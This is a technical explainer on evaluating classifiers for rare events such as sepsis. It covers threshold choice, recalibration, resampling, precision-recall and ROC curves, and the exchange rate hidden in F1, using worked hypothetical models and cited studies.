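### A threshold in the wrong place

At the software's default threshold of 0.5, model B flags no patients, because its highest prediction is 15.8%. It misses all 100 events, yet its accuracy rises from 94.9% to 99%. A and C flag the same patients as before. A team that compared the models at 0.5 would conclude that B was useless, although nothing is wrong with its predictions.

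Hand and colleagues describe a more extreme case. Suppose that for every combination of patient characteristics, between 45% and 49% of people are sick. The rule with the fewest errors classifies everyone as healthy, so it is right more than half the time but finds no sick people.

The remedy is to move the threshold to 1/(1 + K). In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) tested the default threshold of 0.5 on 45 tasks with four types of model. For each model, Musayev picked the threshold with the best F1 on validation data and compared it with 0.5 on separate test data. F1 rose by 0.059 on average, and by 0.101 for random forests. However, the same change did nothing for a random forest on a well-known set of credit-card transactions, so a team that tested only on that set would have wrongly concluded that changing the threshold doesn't generally help random forests.

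The results show that 0.5 is often a poor threshold, although 30 of the 45 tasks used synthetic data and the best threshold for F1 isn't necessarily the right one for safety. The gain was smaller for the rarest events, falling from a peak of 0.120 with 15 to 40 non-events per event to 0.045 with more than 100. Musayev's likely explanation is that validation data with so few events can't locate the best threshold reliably. Calculating the threshold from K avoids that search but requires calibrated probabilities.

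A threshold that suits one hospital may also be wrong for another. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems that use the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37, so Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold.

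### A ranking that mixes events with non-events

Lowering the threshold cannot raise model A's recall without flagging every patient. The 40 events it misses have the same predicted probability, 0.40%, as 9,898 non-events. Any threshold above 0.40% misses all 40 events, and any threshold at or below it flags all 10,000 patients, which raises recall from 60% to 100% but reduces precision to 1%.

Recalibration can't help either, since A is already calibrated. The 1% model is perfectly calibrated too, and *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) uses the same kind of model to show that a calibrated system can be useless.

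To separate what recalibration can fix from what it can't, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the expected loss into three parts:

- Miscalibration is the part that recalibration can remove.
- Grouping loss arises when a model gives the same score to cases whose features imply different risks. Only a model that keeps more of the information in the features can reduce it.
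- Irreducible loss is what remains even for the best possible model with those features. Reducing it takes richer features or better data.

One of their examples has two equally common types of case, with event probabilities of 90% and 10%. A model that predicts 50% for everything is perfectly calibrated, but the average squared gap between its prediction and the true probability is 0.4² = 0.16, all of it grouping loss. They also prove that when recalibration preserves the order of the cases, the original model could already flag, at some threshold, any set that the recalibrated model can flag.

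The results for A alone don't show whether its misses come from grouping loss or from irreducible loss. Comparing A with B helps, because B misses only 5 events and so must catch at least 35 of the 40 that A misses. If both models use the same features, A doesn't use all the information in them, and its developers need a better model. If B also uses a blood test, they may need to add that test.

The study of the Epic model shows both a misplaced threshold and a limited ranking. Setting the threshold locally brought recall to 60% at every site, but the false alarm rate differed. At Michigan, where the AUC was 0.82, the model flagged 17% of the encounters without sepsis. At MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, the AUC was 0.92 and the model flagged 4%. Lowering Michigan's threshold further could raise recall above 60%, but it would also cause more false alarms unless the ranking improved.

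### Probabilities that are off

Distorted probabilities can cause misses even when the ranking and the threshold formula are right. Suppose a software error divides all of B's predictions by four. The high group now has a predicted risk of 4.0%, so a team with K = 19 and a threshold of 5% misses every event. The team can fix this by multiplying the predictions by four or by lowering the threshold to 1.25%. Both fixes flag the same 600 patients.

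Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove this equivalence in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* for any model whose observed event frequency never falls as its prediction rises. If the frequency falls at some point, a single threshold may not be enough, but recalibration still works.

Model C shows that bad probabilities can also be harmless at the thresholds in use. Recalibration changes its 99% to 80% and its 0.001% to 20/9,900, or 0.20%. The summed cross-entropy becomes:

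- 80 × -ln(0.80) = 17.9 for the events with a flag,
- 20 × -ln(0.20) = 32.2 for the false alarms,
- 20 × -ln(20/9,900) = 124.1 for the missed events,
- 9,880 × -ln(9,880/9,900) = 20.0 for the remaining non-events.

After recalibration, C's total cross-entropy is 194.1, or 0.0194 per case. C moves from the highest cross-entropy of the three models to the lowest, but at every threshold from 0.5% to 15% it still flags the same 100 patients and misses the same 20. Recalibration would change decisions only at thresholds between 0.001% and 0.20% or between 80% and 99%. For example, K = 999 gives a threshold of 0.1%, at which the original C does not flag its low group and the recalibrated C flags everyone.

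Recalibration usually works on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 - p)). Platt scaling multiplies them by one number and adds another, while temperature scaling only multiplies. For C, multiplying by 0.471 and subtracting 0.779 gives exactly the corrected probabilities. With multiplication alone, the best factor is about 0.52, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.0201. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that rare events generally need the added number too.

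The solar flare forecasts include a real counterpart to C. The Korean forecasts had a better Brier score than the Dublin ones, but after Dimitriadis and colleagues recalibrated both, Dublin's score was better, at about 0.16 against 0.18. The correction was fitted to the test data, so both recalibrated scores look somewhat better than they should.

Such reversals also occur between successive versions of one model. Developers often save a neural network after each pass through the training data and keep the version with the lowest validation loss. Berta and colleagues found that calibration and discrimination tend to be best at different points in training, so the version with the lowest loss can be a compromise that is best at neither. They recommend recalibrating each version and then choosing the one with the lowest loss. On tables with at least 10,000 rows, this usually gave a lower final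 loss, while results on smaller ones were noisier. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify land use from satellite images. Choosing the version after post-processing, which included temperature scaling and averaging several networks, gave an error rate more than 3 percentage points lower than choosing it before.

Ferrer and Ramos would go further and give calibration measures no role in the final choice. In their view, a proper score already counts everything that matters about the probabilities, and calibration should be checked and repaired during development. C supports part of their argument, because before recalibration it is badly calibrated but still far more useful than the perfectly calibrated 1% model. But their proper scores include the expected cost at a single exchange rate as well as cross-entropy. A team that knows its K can therefore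 accept their argument and still reject the model with the lowest cross-entropy. That model is A before C is recalibrated and C afterwards, and B catches more events than either.

### Telling the causes apart on real data

Real models produce thousands of different probabilities instead of two, but a team can find out why a model misses events by checking the same possible causes on data not used in training.

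The hospital can start by sorting the patients from the highest prediction to the lowest and counting how many it would have to flag to reach a given recall. This count depends only on the order, so the current threshold and the calibration don't affect it. To catch at least 80 of the 100 events, A has to flag all 10,000 patients, B 600 and C 100. To catch 95, A and C both have to flag everyone, and B still needs only 600. If a model needs more flags than the hospital can handle, it doesn't rank the patients well enough for that recall.

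If the number is manageable, the team can compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, especially near the threshold. It can then recalibrate on one part of the data, apply the threshold 1/(1 + K) to another part and see which flags change.

| Finding | Cause of the misses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Enough recall for a manageable number of flags, and probabilities that match the frequencies | Threshold | Move it to 1/(1 + K) |
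| Enough recall for a manageable number of flags, but probabilities that don't match | Probabilities | Recalibrate, or adjust the threshold to compensate |
| Too many flags needed for the required recall | Ranking | A better model, richer features or more data |

A detector can have more than one of these faults. C has bad probabilities, but its 20 misses at a 5% threshold come from its ranking.

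The size of a classifier's calibration error is a poor guide to whether recalibration will prevent misses. Calibration error makes up 40% of C's cross-entropy (0.0129), yet removing it changes no flags at any threshold between 0.5% and 15%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that miscalibration does harm only where the prediction and the observed frequency lie on opposite sides of the threshold. They tested this on 14 hate-speech datasets, using six pre-trained models and 11 thresholds. Their estimate of the harm explained 88% of the variation in how much standard recalibration helped, while the usual measures of calibration error explained very little.

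Musayev also found almost no correlation (-0.087) between calibration error and the benefit of tuning the threshold across 540 comparisons. This may be because even a perfectly calibrated model can benefit from tuning. Model B has no calibration error, but lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 raises its F1 from 0 to 0.271.

A poor ranking is harder to investigate, because an ordinary calibration plot for A would look perfect. Perez-Lebel and colleagues look for subgroups with different event rates among cases with similar predictions. Suppose 500 of the 9,938 patients in A's low group had recent surgery, and 30 of those 500 developed sepsis. Their risk is 6%, above both the predicted 0.40% and a threshold of 5%. Flagging them too would raise A's recall from 60% to 90% and add 470 false alarms. If no such subgroup turns up, the available features may not contain the information needed to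 improve the ranking, although a search can miss subgroups that are small or hard to describe.

### Why resampling can hide the cause

When a model misses events, many developers change the training data. They may copy events (oversampling), discard non-events (undersampling) or create artificial events between real ones (SMOTE). Artificially balancing the data in these ways inflates the predicted probabilities, so more cases pass a fixed threshold of 0.5. Recall improves, but this doesn't show whether the model ranks patients better.

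Resampling to correct class imbalance often hasn't improved the AUC. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a 2022 study of logistic regression in which resampled models strongly overestimated the risk of events. Resampling did not increase the AUC in that study, and it balanced sensitivity against specificity no better than shifting the threshold did. The review also cites a 2024 study of 1,566 prediction models on four health databases, where random oversampling and undersampling generally failed to improve the AUC and led to overestimated risks. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), on clinical risk models, notes that these corrections can raise sensitivity at a chosen threshold, often without increasing the AUC.

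Sources differ on whether recalibration can undo the damage. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and boosted trees on five data sets. SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.052 to 0.061, and Platt scaling then reduced it to 0.021. But the review cites simulations in which recalibration could not always repair the probabilities. Liu offers little evidence on rare events, because events made up at least 23% of cases in four of the five data sets, and the fifth had only 34 events. On that fifth set, undersampling increased the gap from 0.008 to 0.395, mainly because it left only about 50 cases for training.

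F1 did not reflect these differences in calibration. In Liu's averages, it rose from 0.530 to 0.555 with undersampling, which had the worst calibration, and fell to 0.511 after SMOTE and Platt scaling, which had the best. Liu calculated F1 at a threshold of 0.5, where a model with corrected probabilities for rare events may flag very few cases.

Resampling did better in Musayev's comparison. SMOTE combined with a tuned threshold raised F1 by 0.076 on average, compared with 0.059 for a tuned threshold alone. But the advantage came entirely from the small neural network, which gained 0.170 with SMOTE and 0.035 without it. Moving the threshold can't explain that difference, so SMOTE may also have improved the network's ranking. For logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, tuning the threshold without SMOTE gave the larger gain.

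## How precision and recall move against each other

Moving the threshold can raise recall without any resampling, but it usually costs precision. Ten patients are enough to show why. Suppose a model sorts them from the highest predicted risk to the lowest, and their outcomes in that order are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, where 1 is an event. Lowering the threshold flags one more patient at a time:

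| Patients flagged | Outcome of the latest | Events caught | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 75% | 75% | 17% |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 57% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| 9 | 0 | 4 | 44% | 100% | 83% |
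| 10 | 0 | 4 | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that get a flag, or 1 minus the specificity.

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, because every patient already flagged stays flagged. Precision rises if events are more common among the newly flagged patients than among those already flagged, and falls if they are less common. It tends to fall because a useful model gives high scores to most patients who have events. According to *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023), precision never rises as the threshold drops if higher scores always mean a higher chance of an event. In a small sample, however, precision fluctuates by chance as the threshold drops.

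Some thresholds are therefore bad choices. Flagging three patients, for example, gives lower precision and lower recall than flagging four. *Information Retrieval on the web and its evaluation* (2012) describes a common method that smooths out such dips in precision by taking, for each level of recall, the highest precision at any threshold with at least that much recall. At a recall of 50%, this gives a precision of 75% instead of 67%.

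The trade-off applies to one model at different thresholds, but a better model can improve both measures. If a better model ranked the same ten patients in the order 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, flagging the top five would give 80% precision and 100% recall, compared with 60% and 75% for the first model. The three sepsis models are also different models, so changing A's threshold cannot turn it into B, even though the models with higher recall have lower precision.

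Either precision or recall is easy to maximise if the other doesn't matter. Flagging all ten patients gives a recall of 100%, but the precision is only 40%, the same as the prevalence. Flagging only the surest case gives a precision of 100% here, but a recall of 25%. Among the 10,000 sepsis patients, a model that flagged one patient correctly would also have perfect precision, while missing 99 events. F1 combines the two measures to guard against this, though it has other problems.

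### Precision when the prevalence changes

Precision follows from three quantities: the prevalence π, the recall R and the false-alarm rate F. Out of N cases, πN are events, and the model flags R × πN of them. The other (1 - π)N are non-events, and the model flags F × (1 - π)N of those. Dividing the true detections by all flags gives

precision = πR / (πR + (1 - π)F).

The ratio of true detections to false alarms is even simpler: π/(1 - π) × R/F. Model B has a recall of 95% and flags 505 of 9,900 non-events, so F is 5.1% and R/F is 18.6. At a prevalence of 1%, that makes 18.6/99 = 0.19 true detections per false alarm, or a precision of 16%. If only the mix of events and non-events changes, the three models' precision changes as follows:

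| Prevalence | A (recall 60%) | B (recall 95%) | C (recall 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.97% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 67% | 98% |
| 1% | 97% | 16% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 1.8% | 28% |

B's recall is 95% in every row. But nurses using it would make about one unnecessary visit for every two patients with sepsis at a prevalence of 10%, and 54 for every patient with sepsis at 0.1%.

Because real events are scarce, developers often test on data enriched with extra ones. At a prevalence of 50%, all three models look excellent, even though B's false-alarm rate is about 250 times A's. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, call validation at high prevalence "close to no evidence" about use at low prevalence.

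Their evidence comes from finance, where they could check every flag. The detector looked for sudden moves in stock-index futures prices as a sign of an official economic announcement, and they ran it on three sets of dates. Every US Federal Reserve meeting date had an announcement, so precision there had to be 100%. Of the first Fridays of the month, 82% had one, and precision was 91%. Of business days 6 to 16, only about 10% had one, and precision was 18%. The average precision on the first two sets, 95.5%, would have been a large overestimate for the third.

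The formula gives 17.7% for the third set, but it uses the recall on those same dates, about 66%, which a team wouldn't know in advance. With the 90% recall from the meeting dates, the formula would have given 23%, still much closer to the truth than 95.5%.

A team with an enriched test set should therefore take the recall and the false-alarm rate from the test and put the real prevalence into the precision formula. The test set needs many non-events to estimate the false-alarm rate accurately. Suppose a model catches 80 of 100 events and raises no false alarms on 100 non-events. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would raise no false alarms on 100 non-events about one time in twenty. At a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 80%, its precision would be 21%, but the formula would give 100% if the team used the test's false-alarm rate of zero.

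RARE25 was a competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. To match the real prevalence, its organisers resampled the test images to 100 normal ones for each one with cancer, then measured precision at a recall of 90% (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*). Precision was low for most of the 11 teams, although several models ranked images well. One team reported an AUC of 0.78 but a precision of 1% in the development phase, no better than flagging every image. Another had similar AUCs in two evaluations (0.832 and 0.820), but its precision at 90% recall was 1.5% in one and 16.3% in the other. A rise in prevalence from 1% to about 11% would produce a gap of that size.

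Recall and the false-alarm rate may also change, and the formula can't correct for that. The AUC of a third team's model dropped from 0.946 in cross-validation to 0.771 on separate images. Prevalence alone can't cause such a drop, and the team attributed it to differences between hospitals and imaging conditions. Enriched tests can also overstate a model's performance if the added events are unusually obvious.

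### Finley's tornado forecasts

The problem with judging rare-event forecasts by accuracy was already public in 1884. From March to May of that year, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts of whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
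| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times, an accuracy of 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. But Finley's recall was 55% and his precision 28%, although tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of cases. Compared with never forecasting a tornado, he caught 28 more tornadoes and raised 72 more false alarms, so his forecasts were better for anyone who thought a missed tornado was worse than about 2.6 false alarms (72/28).

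Gilbert considered leaving out the 2,680 easy, correct forecasts of no tornado and dividing the hits by all cases with a tornado, a forecast of one, or both. That gives 28/123, or 23%. But he objected that this ratio depends on how common tornadoes are. Later that year the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall, which gives 52% for Finley and doesn't depend on prevalence.

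According to *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, by the US National Weather Service, General William Hazen stopped the forecasts in 1887 because of a belief that predicting a tornado would do more harm than the tornado itself.

### Precision-recall and ROC curves

When researchers plot a model's performance at every threshold, they again choose whether to include prevalence. A precision-recall curve plots precision, which depends on prevalence, against recall, while a ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate, neither of which depends on it. Both curves use columns from the table of ten patients.

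*Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) notes that, for a given number of events and non-events, each point on the ROC curve corresponds to one point on the precision-recall curve, except where recall is zero. If one model's curve is higher everywhere on one plot, it is also higher everywhere on the other, and that model has the larger area under both curves. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that when the models' curves cross, the two areas can rank the models differently, in which case the precision-recall area favours the model that does better among the highest-scored cases.

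Random scores give an ROC area of 0.5 at any prevalence, but a precision-recall area about equal to the prevalence. In an example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), lowering the prevalence from 50% to 5% left the ROC curve unchanged but cut the precision-recall area from 0.918 to 0.463.

Researchers usually calculate the area under the precision-recall curve as average precision, which multiplies the precision at each threshold by the gain in recall there and adds up the results. For the ten patients, this is the mean of the precision at the four events, (1 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/7)/4 = 0.75. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.79, because the event ranks above the non-event in 19 of the 24 possible pairs.

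Joining the points with straight lines is correct on a ROC plot but can badly mislead on a precision-recall plot. Model A has a precision of 97% at a recall of 60% and a precision of 1% at a recall of 100%. A straight line between these points gives a precision of 49% at a recall of 80%. To reach that recall, the hospital would have to flag a random half of the low-risk group, which would catch 20 more events but add 4,949 false alarms, reducing precision to 1.6%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give a formula for the correct curve between two points and warn that some popular software doesn't use it.

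### Which area suits rare events

The three sepsis models show how much can depend on the choice of area:

| | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, at any prevalence | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | B |
| Average precision at 50% prevalence | 0.800 | 0.927 | 0.898 | B |
| Average precision at 10% | 0.638 | 0.645 | 0.802 | C |
| Average precision at 1% | 0.585 | 0.151 | 0.642 | C |
| Average precision at 0.1% | 0.449 | 0.017 | 0.227 | A |

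Saito and Rehmsmeier made an influential case for precision-recall plots by simulating a model with a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. With 1,000 events and 1,000 non-events, the model raises 160 false alarms, and about 75% of its flags are right. With 10,000 non-events, it raises 1,600 false alarms, and only about 25% of its flags are right. The point on the ROC plot is the same in both cases, so a reader may not realise how many false alarms a 16% rate means.

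One study compared five gene-finding tools on a worm genome with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest ROC AUC, 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a ROC AUC of 0.772 and the highest precision-recall area, 0.106. A biologist who can check only the top candidates has good reason to prefer MiRFinder.

*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of screening for a heart-rhythm disorder, selects models by average precision because it is sensitive to the top of the ranked list, where a screening tool operates. The study also reports the AUC and cautions that average precision isn't comparable between data sets with different prevalence.

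In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply that the ROC curve hides no information, because anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from it. They simulated three models at ratios of one event to 1, 9 and 99 non-events. The area under the ROC curve stayed the same, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. Subtracting the prevalence from the precision-recall area, or dividing the area by it, didn't remove the effect, because its size depends on the model. For users who care mainly about the highest-ranked cases, they recommend the part of the ROC area up to a maximum false-alarm rate, such as 10%. They still consider precision-recall curves highly informative for comparing models on the same data set.

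Their results hold if the extra non-events resemble the old ones. Richardson and colleagues show that adding only non-events that are easy to classify raises the AUC but does not change the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose the hospital adds 90,000 healthy outpatients to the test set, and model B gives all of them lower scores than any patient with sepsis. Its AUC rises from 0.95 to 0.995, but its average precision stays at 0.151 and the nurses get the same alarms. A high AUC for a rare event may therefore mean only that most of the non-events were easy to classify.

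McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the choice should depend on which ranking mistakes matter, not on how rare the event is. They prove that swapping a neighbouring event and non-event into the right order raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top. The ten patients contain two such mistakes:

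| Correction | AUC | Average precision | Flags needed to catch all four events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.75 | 7 |
| Swap patients 2 and 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 7 |
| Swap patients 6 and 7 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 6 |

Average precision gives more credit to the first swap, which doesn't help a hospital that must catch every event. The second swap lets that hospital flag one fewer case. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend the AUC when misses are harmful, as in cancer screening, and the precision-recall area when false alarms are costly, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. The case for the AUC is weaker than this advice suggests, because the AUC gives both swaps equal credit instead of favouring the one that helps to avoid misses. Its advantage over average precision here is that it doesn't favour the other swap.

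They also warn that choosing a classifier by the area under its precision-recall curve can favour groups in which events are more common. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, one way of selecting by this area worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Results on four real data sets were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, and the effect grew as the prevalences diverged.

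Many people believe that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better metric when events are rare, but papers that state this often lack a good source. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common citation was a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which discusses precision-recall and ROC curves but doesn't claim that the area under one is a better metric than the area under the other.

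Rare events also make the precision-recall curve hard to estimate, as *Resolving power* points out, so a small difference in area may be noise. Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and object that the precision-recall area mixes discrimination with prevalence and ignores true negatives. They also reject the partial ROC area, because a fixed limit on false alarms or misses has no basis in the costs of the two errors. But they don't treat a high AUROC as proof that a model is worth using. No AUROC can prove that, whether events are rare or common, because it ignores how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

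## What F1 rewards and what it hides

Unlike the AUROC, F1 weighs misses against false alarms. But the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss depends on the model's own F1 score, so nobody chooses that number and it differs between models. Researchers still use F1 widely. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) estimates that about 10% of the papers at CVPR 2025, a large computer vision conference, use or mention it.

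### A measure from information retrieval

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals:

F1 = 2 / (1/P + 1/R) = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The last denominator is the number of flagged cases plus the number of events, because each true positive belongs to both groups. Model C flags 100 patients, and 100 patients have sepsis, so its F1 is 2 × 80 / (100 + 100) = 0.80.

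The formula comes from research on document search. The computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen set it out in *Evaluation*, a chapter of his 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval*. He compared the set of relevant documents with the set that a search returns, counted the documents that belong to only one of the two sets, and divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. F1 is 1 minus the result. Model C has 20 misses and 20 false alarms, so its F1 is 1 - 40/200, which is again 0.80.

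According to *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023), the organisers of a 1992 conference on extracting information from text reportedly gave the F-measure its name by accident, taking it from a different function F in the same book.

The harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of two numbers than the ordinary average does, and it can never be more than twice the smaller one. A model therefore can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of the two measures:

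| | Precision | Recall | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag all 10,000 patients | 1% | 100% | 50.5% | 10% | 2% |
| A | 96.8% | 60% | 78.4% | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| B | 15.8% | 95% | 55.4% | 38.8% | 27.1% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The same property makes F1 insensitive to improvements in whichever measure is already high. If B caught the five patients it misses, with no extra false alarms, its F1 would rise only from 0.271 to 0.284. Halving its false alarms instead would raise F1 to 0.42.

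Van Rijsbergen justified the harmonic mean by diminishing returns. A user might give up one unit of precision for one unit of recall, but wouldn't make the same trade again. Christen and colleagues reply that the geometric mean has this property too, so the choice looks arbitrary. Piérard and colleagues offer a better defence. They start from axioms that any sensible ranking of classifiers should satisfy, and show that rankings by F1 satisfy them while rankings by the arithmetic or geometric mean of precision and recall don't. That supports using the harmonic mean to combine the two measures, but a hospital still has to decide how much weight to give each.

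### True negatives and the choice of positive class

The F1 formula doesn't include true negatives. Adding the 90,000 healthy outpatients who raised model B's AUC would therefore leave its F1 unchanged, since B flags none of them. For rare events this is mostly an advantage.

The formula also treats the two classes differently, so the result depends on which one counts as positive. Suppose a programmer computes F1 for "no sepsis" instead of sepsis:

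| | F1 for sepsis | F1 for "no sepsis" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.741 | 0.998 |
| B | 0.271 | 0.974 |
| C | 0.800 | 0.998 |
| Never flag anyone | 0 | 0.995 |

With the labels swapped, a detector that never gives an alarm scores higher than B. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, describes a similar problem in software that labels words by part of speech. The word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time. A program that always guesses "noun" has 100% recall and 90% precision for nouns, so its F1 is 0.95, though it never finds a verb. Powers reports that developers often raised their scores by replacing statistical methods with this kind of guessing.

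Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, consider F1's unequal treatment of the positive and negative classes a problem when both kinds of error are serious, as in classifying tumours as benign or malignant. In a safety system, the dangerous event should always be the positive class, and anyone reporting F1 should state that it is.

### The best threshold is half the best F1

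Lipton and colleagues also worked out which threshold gives a calibrated model its highest F1. The result follows from a short argument about averages, which holds for large test sets:

1. Write F1 as 2TP / (flagged cases + events).
2. Flag one more case, with event probability p. On average, the numerator rises by 2p. The denominator rises by 1, because the number of events is fixed.
3. Adding 2p to the top of a fraction and 1 to the bottom raises its value only if 2p is greater than the fraction. The extra flag therefore raises F1 only if p is greater than F1/2.
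4. Starting from the most probable cases, a team should keep adding flags until p falls to half of the F1 reached so far. That F1 is then the highest the model can achieve.

The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the model's best F1, so it is never above 0.5. Lowering a safety system's default threshold of 0.5 to improve F1 therefore moves it in the right direction, but the new threshold is usually still too high. With K = 19 the threshold should be 0.05, and maximizing F1 gives that value only if the model's best F1 is 0.10.

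The argument assumes that the best rule has a single threshold. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012) prove in *Optimizing F-Measures* that no classifier can beat a threshold on the true probability. Developers still rely on this result when they want a high F1. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) describes the usual method as estimating the probabilities and then searching for the best threshold.

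### The exchange rate inside F1

Putting t = F1/2 into K = (1 - t)/t gives

K = 2/F1 - 1.

| | Best F1 | Best threshold for F1 | Implied K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.741 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| B | 0.271 | 0.14 | 6.4 |
| C, once recalibrated | 0.800 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

A team that tunes each model for F1 would therefore treat a miss as being as bad as 6.4 false alarms when using B, but only 1.5 when using C. The nurse would visit a patient with a calibrated risk of 25% under B's threshold but not under C's, even though the harm to the patient is the same in both cases.

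The implied K also falls as a model improves. If a team raises its best F1 from 0.27 to 0.80 and then retunes the threshold to maximize F1, the risk needed to trigger a response nearly triples.

F1 penalises a miss more than a false alarm for every imperfect model (K is above 1), although *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) criticises it for treating all errors as equal. FP and FN have the same weight in the denominator, but the number of events is fixed, so each additional miss also removes a true positive. The two penalties become more nearly equal as F1 approaches 1.

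An example from Christen and colleagues shows how much one F1 can conceal. Two classifiers each examine 1,000 cases, of which 300 are positive:

| | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision classifier | 105 | 12 | 94% | 65% | 0.769 |
| High-recall classifier | 20 | 148 | 65% | 93% | 0.769 |

The high-recall classifier has 85 fewer misses and 136 more false alarms, or 1.6 extra false alarms for each miss avoided. At a score of 0.769, F1 weights one miss the same as 2/0.769 - 1 = 1.6 false alarms, which is why the two classifiers tie. For anyone who thinks a miss is worse than 1.6 false alarms, the high-recall classifier is better. Christen and colleagues conclude that researchers should never report F1 without precision and recall.

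When models are compared by F1, the highest F1 among them determines how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet (2015), in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures*, prove that the classifier with the highest F1 also has the lowest weighted total of errors when each miss has weight 1 - F1/2 and each false alarm has weight F1/2, where F1 is the highest score available. For the three sepsis models, this gives K = 1.5. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 1.5, the totals are 50 for C, 62 for A and 512.5 for B.

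C is still the best model at K = 19, so a team that considers a miss as bad as 19 false alarms would happen to choose correctly by F1. Compared with C, B catches 15 more events but raises 485 more false alarms, so B is better once a miss is worse than 485/15, or about 32, false alarms. A team with K = 50 that chose by F1 would get the wrong model and see no sign of the mistake.

### A model that knows nothing flags everyone

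Lipton and colleagues prove another odd result. If a model gives every case the same probability, the way to maximise its expected F1 is to flag every case, however rare the event. Take the model that predicts 1% for each of the 10,000 patients, and suppose the hospital flags some of them at random:

| Patients flagged | Expected events caught | F1 at that number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 |
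| 1,000 | 10 | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.020 |

Each additional flag raises F1 slightly. With everyone flagged, half of F1 is 0.99%, just below the predicted 1%, which agrees with the threshold rule. This threshold implies K = 100. A hospital with K = 19 has a threshold of 5%, so it would flag nobody on these predictions.

Real systems can come close to this. Lipton and colleagues studied software that labels medical articles with terms from a list of 26,853. If the software loses the features that help it recognise a rare term, tuning for the average F1 over all terms makes it apply that term often. Similarly, if a hospital's sepsis model stopped receiving laboratory data, an automatic routine that retuned its threshold for F1 could set the threshold so low that nurses were sent to every bed.

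### Precision and recall with shifting weights

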